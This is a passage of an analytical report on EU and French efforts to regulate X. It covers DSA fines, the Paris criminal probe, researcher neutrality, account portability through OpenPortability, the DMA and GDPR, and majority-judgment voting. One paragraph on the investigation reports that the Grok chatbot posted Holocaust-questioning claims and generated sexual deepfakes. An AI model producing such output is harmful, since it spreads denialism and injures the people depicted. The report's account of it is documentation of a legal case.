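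Other laws might allow suspension where the DSA does not, but French courts have been cautious. In May 2024 the government blocked TikTok in New Caledonia during riots. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled in 2025 that the block was unlawful because it was total, indefinite and imposed before less drastic measures had been tried. Suspension still has political support. 24matins' *Marine Tondelier vise X, Elon Musk riposte sur un ton explosif* (2026) reported in August that Tondelier, the Green candidate for president, wanted the power to ban X during the campaign in case of interference.

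Brazil offers the best evidence that suspending a platform can work. Its Supreme Court blocked X in August 2024 after the company defied court orders and failed to appoint a legal representative. X then complied, and service returned in less than six weeks. But the block also silenced every Brazilian user of X who had done nothing wrong. This is the strongest objection to making suspension an ordinary penalty, especially just before an election, when people most need to argue.

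### Enforcement by December 2026

On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first penalty under the DSA, fining X €120 million for breaching transparency obligations. According to the Commission's announcement, X sold "verified" badges without properly checking who the buyers were, kept an inadequate register of advertisements and barred researchers from public data. The last finding supports ISC-PIF's complaint that X does not respect Article 40. None of the three findings concerns ranking. In July 2026 the EU accepted measures X had proposed to remedy the infringements, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

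The Commission has been investigating X since December 2023 and began asking about its feed algorithm in early 2025. In January 2026 it extended the investigation to the risks of X's recommender, including those of switching to a Grok-based system, and opened a separate case on Grok itself. The Grok case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, and the Commission had apparently announced no finding on the recommender.

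The Commission has moved further against other feeds. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had found Instagram and Facebook in breach of the DSA because of addictive features, including personalised recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November, concerns "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. In this preliminary finding, the Commission faults both TikTok's risk assessment and its attempts to reduce the risk.

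These cases confirm that the Commission will treat ranking as a systemic risk. But they concern health and compulsive use, where the Commission can cite harm to individuals without judging anyone's politics. Chavalarias's claim about democratic debate still has no precedent. Vergnolle asks what regulators can achieve on contested harms if they fail in a case about child abuse images, whose illegality is hardly in doubt. She also notes that the American administration is pressing Europe to enforce the DSA less.

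### The French criminal investigation

Only the Commission can enforce the DSA's systemic-risk rules against X, but French authorities can prosecute crimes. On 12 January 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office received two reports alleging that X's algorithm was being used for foreign interference. Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, says the reports came from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament from Emmanuel Macron's party, and a cybersecurity director in the public administration. Bothorel complained of a narrower range of voices on X and of Musk's personal interventions.

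On 9 July 2025 the prosecutors passed the case to the gendarmerie. Their statement, Parquet de Paris (2025), lists the two main offences as tampering with a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one, both as part of an organised group. France created the tampering offence to deal with hackers, and it does not obviously cover an owner who changes his own software.

X refused to hand over its algorithm and real-time data about posts, and accused the prosecutors of distorting the law for political ends. It also objected to the experts it said would examine the data. In a statement quoted in LatestLY's *Elon Musk-Run X Calls Out French Authorities' Investigation as Politically Motivated*, X described Chavalarias as the leader of an "Escape X" campaign (HelloQuitteX). It said that Maziyar Panahi, his co-author on the simulation and the audit, had worked with him on research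 showing "open hostility towards X".

Belanger (2025) reported in *Researcher threatens X with lawsuit after falsely linking him to French probe* that Panahi denied any involvement and threatened to sue. Chavalarias did not respond to a request for comment, according to ThePrint. He did not mention any role in the investigation when he testified to the deputies in March 2026.

In their July 2025 statement, the prosecutors credited "contributions" from French researchers but named nobody. Pakistan Today's *Paris officials clarify probe focuses on Musk's X algorithm, not personal information* (2025) reported that they responded to X's privacy complaint by saying their request did not cover private user data. It also presents the two men's role as a fact, but the only known source for that claim is X. Chavalarias may have contributed research, been the prosecutors' choice of expert, or done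 neither.

The investigation grew well beyond the algorithm. In November 2025 prosecutors began examining French-language posts in which Grok questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz, and in January 2026 they added sexual deepfakes made by Grok. Officers searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. X called the allegations baseless, and Musk called the search a political attack. Prosecutors summoned him for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

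On 6 May 2026 the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which puts independent investigating judges in charge. This appears to be the latest formal step. The prosecutors listed nine groups of offences and asked the judges to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a stage that comes before any decision on a trial (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Only one of the nine, falsifying the operation of a data-processing system, clearly resembles the original complaint about the algorithm. A conviction on any of the other eight would not show whether X's ranking harms debate.

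### Whether a campaigner can audit a platform

X's complaint about Chavalarias deserves a serious answer whether or not the prosecutors chose him. He has called X dangerous and wants people to be able to leave it. Someone with those views might look harder for faults than for evidence that the system works well.

Article 37 of the DSA requires auditors to have proven objectivity. Article 40 requires vetted researchers to be independent of commercial interests and to disclose who funds their work, but not to be neutral about the platform. The difference makes sense because other researchers can check a published study, whereas an auditor may see confidential data that nobody else can re-examine.

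His team audited X in 2023, before the campaign, and reported several results that do not support his thesis, such as the feed's weak amplification of negative posts in general. His public statements have been less careful, and his errors about toxicity after Musk's purchase and about independent voters both make X look worse.

His views are not unusual among French scientists. In January 2025 the Conseil scientifique du CNRS (2025), the scientific council of his employer, voted 20 to 0 for a text that blames X's algorithms for making the network unsuitable for calm debate. But a company could fairly reply that the vote shows a shared opinion, not an independent measurement.

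Chavalarias can be a credible researcher on X as long as others can check his data and methods, but he would be a poor choice as the only expert in a criminal case. A court could give the same data to two or more teams, including one without a public position on X, and let the company's experts challenge the results. X has weakened its objection by closing access to its data, because the public now depends more on critics who had already collected some.

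Prosecutors face a similar problem. Noude (2026) reported in August that Johanna Brousse, head of the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, was about to publish a book calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. Her office had already asked for this, and the decision is up to the judges. But a book about an open case makes it easier for X to call the prosecution political.

### Vague risks and free speech

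X says the French case will ultimately restrict free speech, but the DSA's language on civic discourse is a better example of that danger than a criminal case about child abuse images. The DSA does not define a "negative effect", and a government could easily see one in its opponents' success. A company facing a fine of 6% of its turnover might demote lawful but angry posts as a precaution, without users ever knowing. ISC-PIF cites Romania's cancelled presidential election of 2024 as evidence of how much platforms affect democracies, but the cancellation also shows how drastically a state can respond to suspected online manipulation.

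The DSA offers some protection against platforms suppressing lawful opinions to please a regulator. Article 34 also counts damage to freedom of expression and media pluralism as a systemic risk, so a platform that did this could be in breach. The Commission would still have to balance one broad risk against another.

Chavalarias offered the deputies a narrower standard. He said that a feed should neither over-represent toxic posts nor hide real problems and suggest that all is well. A regulator applying this standard would compare the feed with what the followed accounts posted, without having to decide which opinions are good for democracy. This standard would protect angry protesters better than a duty to reduce toxicity would. But useful ranking also departs from strict proportion, for instance when it demotes spam or helps small accounts find readers, so a regulator would still have to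 decide which departures are harmful.

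## Portable accounts, open networks and a different voting rule

Chavalarias's other proposals rely less on regulators and more on users, who could change their ranking rule or leave the network and take their contacts with them. He also wants a voting rule that is harder to manipulate.

### The telephone comparison

Chavalarias often compares social networks with mobile phones. Customers used to lose their number when they changed operator, so many stayed with one that treated them badly. Regulators then forced operators to let customers keep their numbers. He told the Assemblée nationale that people should be able to move from X to Bluesky, a rival network, in the same way.

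Effective portability is a user's ability to take data and contacts to another service, continuously and in usable form. ISC-PIF's *Research project* likens it to keeping both a phone number and an address book. Interoperability lets people on separate services communicate, as customers of different phone operators can call each other. Algorithmic pluralism means letting users choose among many ranking algorithms instead of having one imposed by the platform. Decentralisation means that many independent hosts run the network, so nobody can buy all of it.

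Keeping a telephone number is useful only because operators already connect one another's calls. X has no such connection with other networks, so someone who leaves can take a list of contacts, but the contacts who stay on X cannot follow the new account.

Mastodon and Bluesky avoid this problem among their own users by using open protocols, public technical standards that let separately run services exchange posts and followers. Chavalarias described such a network to the deputies as 10,000 machines with 10,000 owners. ISC-PIF argues that if a billionaire buys one Mastodon host, its users can move to another in a few clicks and keep their audience. Nobody can buy the protocol itself, just as nobody can buy the protocol that connects the web.

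ISC-PIF concedes that Bluesky has fallen behind on decentralisation and describes it as decentralisable only in principle. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net joined Chavalarias's campaign to leave X but prefers Mastodon. In *We're leaving Twitter…*, the group says it fears that Bluesky will repeat Twitter's mistakes. An open standard protects users only if they have another provider to move to. E-mail is also an open standard, but a few companies host most of the world's mailboxes.

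Robin Berjon, who testified alongside Chavalarias, works on Eurosky, a European platform compatible with Bluesky. The tool Bounce can move an account and its followers from Bluesky to Mastodon, according to *Bounce lets you move your followers from Bluesky to Mastodon*.

### Choosing a ranking algorithm

ISC-PIF gives two arguments for algorithmic pluralism. Users who notice that their ranker is faulty can replace it, and a fault that nobody notices affects only the people who use that ranker.

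The first argument depends on users noticing, which they often won't. The extra toxic posts in the audit of X amounted to about one in every hundred. The second argument doesn't depend on users noticing. Suppose each ranker has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. With a single ranker, there is a 1% chance that everyone is affected. With ten equally popular rankers that fail independently, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one fails, but each failure affects only a tenth of users. The average number of people affected is the same, but a failure affecting everybody during an election becomes extremely unlikely.

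That gain shrinks if most people keep the default ranker, because its faults still reach all of them. X already offers a choice between its algorithm and a chronological feed, which ISC-PIF calls "notoriously impractical", and most people use the algorithm. Rankers can also share a fault. In the simulation by Chavalarias and his colleagues, all three trained rankers over-represented negative posts because they were optimized for engagement. Rankers from ten companies competing for clicks might do the same. Pluralism therefore protects better against an accident or a meddling owner than against a bias that every company has a commercial reason to share.

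Users could get this choice without leaving their current platform. The Future of Tech Institute, a think tank, recommends in *Opening social media* that large platforms open up to outside firms, which could then replace the platforms' algorithms, moderation or search, according to MLex's *Widen EU's DMA interoperability rules to social media, think tank report recommends* (2026). The philosopher Anne Alombert, in *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives*, similarly calls for "unbundling" social networks and letting citizens recommend content. She argues that a network's owner need not be the one who recommends its content.

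If users could choose an outside service to rank their feeds on X, they would keep all their followers. But X would still hold the data, and its owner could degrade or cut off the outside services' access, so regulators would have to supervise the arrangement permanently. Users who move to an open network escape the owner's control but lose most of their audience, so this option depends on a great many people moving.

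Letting users choose how their feeds are ranked is also in tension with Chavalarias's view that debate requires people to see much the same information. Conservatives and socialists could each pick feeds that match their politics. In the audit of X, strangers' posts added political variety, so someone who chose a ranker that removed them might see less disagreement.

Chavalarias could reply that users would at least know what kind of feed they had chosen. That would address his complaint about hidden rules, but not the problem of fragmentation. Researchers at ISC-PIF want to find out whether decentralised networks encourage diverse opinions or polarisation, and whether pluralism is enough to reduce the bias they measured on X.

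### How OpenPortability works

In November 2024 Chavalarias urged radio listeners to get ready to leave X by 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, as French Digital Council's *Musk is not our project. Here is another one* (2024) reported. "Many users are trapped on X by their audience," he said in Gulf News' *French researchers aim to ease X refugees' path with 'HelloQuitX'*. His institute and a group of volunteers built OpenPortability to help them, and the HelloQuitteX campaign publicised it. According to ISC-PIF's *General principles*, it works as follows:

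1. The user logs in to X and to Mastodon or Bluesky through OpenPortability, which records that the accounts belong to the same person.
2. The user asks X for a personal archive and uploads two files from it, which list the user's followers and the accounts the user follows.
3. The user gives OpenPortability temporary permission to act on the new account.
4. OpenPortability then makes the new account follow the people the user followed on X, provided they have registered too. More matches appear as more people register.

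The tool moves only contacts. Old posts stay on X, so the tool falls short of the portability Chavalarias advocates. It also does not close the X account.

Users can also donate their lists to research, though the service does not require it (ISC-PIF, 2025). The lists include people who never agreed to take part. The institute stores only their account numbers, but an account number leads to a public profile.

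HelloQuitteX (2025) announced on 7 February that reconnection was possible, more than two weeks after the planned departure date. By then more than 33,000 people had registered, and the platform held more than 47 million links, or about 1,400 per person. In March 2026 Chavalarias spoke of several tens of thousands of users. The software record for ISC-PIF's *OpenPortability* shows that developers were still updating the code that May. The user and link counts measure interest in moving, but not how many links people restored or how many people stopped using X.

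### The backlash and the cost

Chavalarias told the deputies that people who felt their influence threatened had responded with online harassment, attacks in parliament and in far-right media, and attempts at legal action. He said the legal attempts failed because he had broken no law, and complained that public institutions had not supported him. At the same hearing, the left-wing deputy Arnaud Saint-Martin recalled that members of the far-right Rassemblement National had questioned Chavalarias's neutrality in a parliamentary committee.

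Chavalarias says in his defence that HelloQuitteX was only a pun used for publicity and that the real work was a research platform. But the press release issued under that name called on journalists and politicians to move the centre of public debate away from X. Offering a tool to anyone with an X account is easy to defend as public research, but a critic may fairly object when a public research institute also campaigns to change where people hold their debates.

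Chavalarias wants the European Union to take over the work, which only two researchers had been doing, and to fund it properly. He did not name a budget, but he said an account on Mastodon or Bluesky costs about one euro a year, or €100 million a year for 100 million users. He did not explain what the figure includes. Moderation, which volunteers provide on many Mastodon servers, would probably cost more on a network of that size.

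### What 50 recovered followers imply

If someone has 1,000 followers on X, and 5% of them have moved to Bluesky and registered with OpenPortability, the tool can restore at most 50 of those followers, however well the software works.

This is a network effect, meaning that a service is worth more to each user when more of the people they want to reach are on it. The effect is even stronger for the network as a whole, because a link can be rebuilt elsewhere only if both users move. If a random 5% of users move, only 0.25% of the links between users (0.05 × 0.05) can be rebuilt. If half move, a quarter of the links can be.

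People do not move at random, though. If the 1,000 followers include 100 colleagues who all agree to leave together, the user keeps all 100, and they may matter more than the rest. This is why a common departure date makes sense. Some audiences also matter more than their size suggests. Berjon told the deputies that Bluesky sends more readers to news sites than any other social network, although it has a tenth as many users. Bluesky users can share links freely, while X, he said, had made posts linking to news sites practically invisible.

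Many people will sensibly post on both networks, so that they keep their 1,000 followers and have a refuge if X gets worse. But their posts on X give everyone else a reason to stay. X's owner can also make leaving harder. According to ISC-PIF, the company banned Mastodon's account and links to some Mastodon servers during an earlier wave of departures in 2022.

Moving to another platform may sort people politically more than choosing a feed would. A campaign against Musk timed for Trump's inauguration presumably appealed most to their opponents. If those people leave X, both they and the users who stay will see fewer opposing views. Portability can therefore weaken X's hold over its users while making the public more divided. Interoperability would avoid this, because people could leave X without losing touch with anyone on it.

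### Whether the project applied European law

Chavalarias told the deputies that HelloQuitteX simply aimed to apply European law, which gives Europeans a right to the effective portability of their data. ISC-PIF attributes this right to the Digital Services Act, but the passages it quotes come from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU regulation that sets competition duties for firms designated as gatekeepers.

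One of the passages, which ISC-PIF calls "Art. 59", is actually recital 59. It belongs to the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty by itself. The other, Article 6(9), is binding. It obliges a gatekeeper to give users free and effective portability of the data they provide or generate, including continuous access in real time. The text published by EUR-Lex limits this duty to services that the European Commission has listed in a designation decision.

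On 16 October 2024 the European Commission decided not to designate X's social network under the DMA, because it found that X was not an important gateway for businesses to reach users. OpenPortability opened less than two months later. The Commission's 2026 review of the DMA, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament, the Council*, lists four designated social networks as of April 2026: TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. X therefore did not breach Article 6(9) by withholding the kind of portability that Chavalarias wants.

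The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies to X. It gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided in a machine-readable format and pass it to another service without hindrance (GDPR.eu, *Art. 20 GDPR Right to data portability*). A company must send the data directly to the other service only if this is technically feasible. The right covers automated processing based on consent or a contract (Fraunhofer FOKUS, *GDPR Article 20*).

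OpenPortability's users relied on this right when they asked X for their archives, as Chavalarias told the deputies. But the GDPR does not require continuous access or a ready-made connection to other services. Twitter used to offer free interfaces that did much of this, but X closed them. So the project applied a weaker European law than the one he cites, then tried to provide by other means what the DMA requires of X's larger rivals.

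Designating X as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) would help less than Chavalarias suggests. Users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok can already take their posts and likes elsewhere, according to the European Commission's *DMA Review*, but they can't stay connected to friends who remain on the old platform. That would require interoperability, which the DMA imposes only on messaging services such as WhatsApp.

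The Commission decided in April 2026 that it was too early to extend this duty to social networks. Its contractor's study had found that the technical problems were greater than for messaging and that demand was limited. Limited demand is a weak reason, since few people ask for something they have never been able to try. *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up Behind Big Tech’s Gates* (2026), on the digital rights blog Deeplinks, points out that interoperability would let people switch to a more private service and still talk to friends on larger ones. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* explains that the extension would have forced gatekeepers such as Meta to open their networks. It would not have covered X.

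### Schools, officials and citizens

In his interview with Droits & Libertés, Chavalarias calls for individuals, groups and institutions to act together, because the problem affects the whole system. For individuals, he proposes media education on what a social network does, what freedom they have on it and how to choose a good one. Such lessons might persuade more people to change their feed or their network, if better ones exist. But they would not reveal a hidden ranking rule, and he cites no evidence of how well they work. Alombert adds that governments should limit the power of platforms before they try to control how citizens use them.

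For groups, he wants new networks that do not target users with advertising and let them leave without losing their audience. Politicians could help. He told the deputies that nobody should have to visit X to read what an elected representative says, and that officials should not use networks that break the law, especially as their main or only channel.

Officials who publish everything on an open network first, then copy it to X, lose almost none of their audience and give people one less reason to stay on X. Leaving X entirely would abandon the voters who remain there to rival voices. Governments could adopt the publish-first rule immediately, without help from the EU or Elon Musk. The French Digital Council, an official advisory body, went further and stopped posting on X in October 2024.

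### Majority judgment

Chavalarias's institutional proposal is to change the voting rule. In a French presidential election, each voter chooses one candidate, and if nobody wins a majority, the top two go to a second round. He considers this system very vulnerable to campaigns that divide voters or play on their emotions. In 2002 the Socialist Lionel Jospin missed the second round by fewer than 200,000 votes after several other left-wing candidates split the left's vote. A manipulator may be able to eliminate a candidate by moving a few supporters to a close ally, without winning anyone over to the other side.

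He would replace this system with majority judgment, which the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki invented at the CNRS. Voters grade every candidate, and the highest median grade wins. Here is an example with 100 voters:

| Candidate | Very good | Good | Passable | Reject | Median grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 0 | 10 | 45 | Passable |
| B | 20 | 45 | 25 | 10 | Good |

A candidate's median grade is the one in the middle when all 100 grades are lined up from best to worst. The 50th and 51st grades are both "passable" for A and "good" for B, so B wins. A has more enthusiasts, but nearly half the voters reject A. A third candidate would not change either median as long as voters kept the same grades for A and B, so the vote-splitting that hurt Jospin would not occur.

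Balinski and Laraki argue that the median also resists exaggeration. Suppose the 45 voters who love A are the same 45 who honestly consider B "good". Some of them might grade B "reject" to help A. If the highest average won, with 3 points for "very good" and 0 for "reject", 16 such voters would be enough to elect A. Under majority judgment, 14 would not change B's median. With more than 14, B drops to "passable" and ties with A. The rule then repeatedly removes one median grade from each candidate until the medians differ, and A wins only if at least 35 of the 45 exaggerate.

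Droits & Libertés says the method is the least manipulable and eliminates the *vote utile*, in which people abandon their favourite for someone with a better chance. The second claim is largely right, because a voter can give top grades to both candidates. But tactical voting remains possible, as the 35 exaggerators show. Balinski and Laraki's guarantee applies to voters who want a candidate's final grade to match their honest opinion, not to voters who only care who wins. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that voters can sometimes gain by voting tactically under any rule with three or more possible winners, unless one person decides everything or chance plays a part.

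Voting theorists also object that majority judgment can overrule a majority. In the same example, suppose the ten voters who find A "passable" are the ten who reject B. Then 55 of the 100 voters prefer A to B, and A would win a second round. Defenders reply that a head-to-head vote ignores how strongly people feel, and that 45 rejections should count for more than a mild preference. This will not convince someone who thinks democracy means that the majority decides between two candidates.

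Voters can make their favourite lose by turning up. If all five voters in an election grade A "passable", while two grade B "good" and three reject B, A wins. If two more people then vote, grading A "very good" and B "good", B has four "good" grades out of seven and wins, although both newcomers preferred A.

Grades also mean different things to different people, and a polarised electorate may use only the top and bottom ones. The method then becomes little more than a vote of approval or rejection.

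This theory does not address propaganda, because a rule that resists dishonest ballots still counts the honest ballots of people whom a campaign has misled. If a smear leads seven voters in a hundred to lower B's grade, B's median stays at "good", but the median of a candidate closer to the boundary between grades would drop. Chavalarias's best argument for the method is therefore that it prevents vote-splitting and makes it harder for a candidate to win when nearly half the country rejects them.

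Using this voting rule to elect a president would require amending Article 7 of the French constitution, which prescribes an absolute majority and a second round. Parliament could try the rule first in legislative elections, because it can change their voting system by ordinary law.
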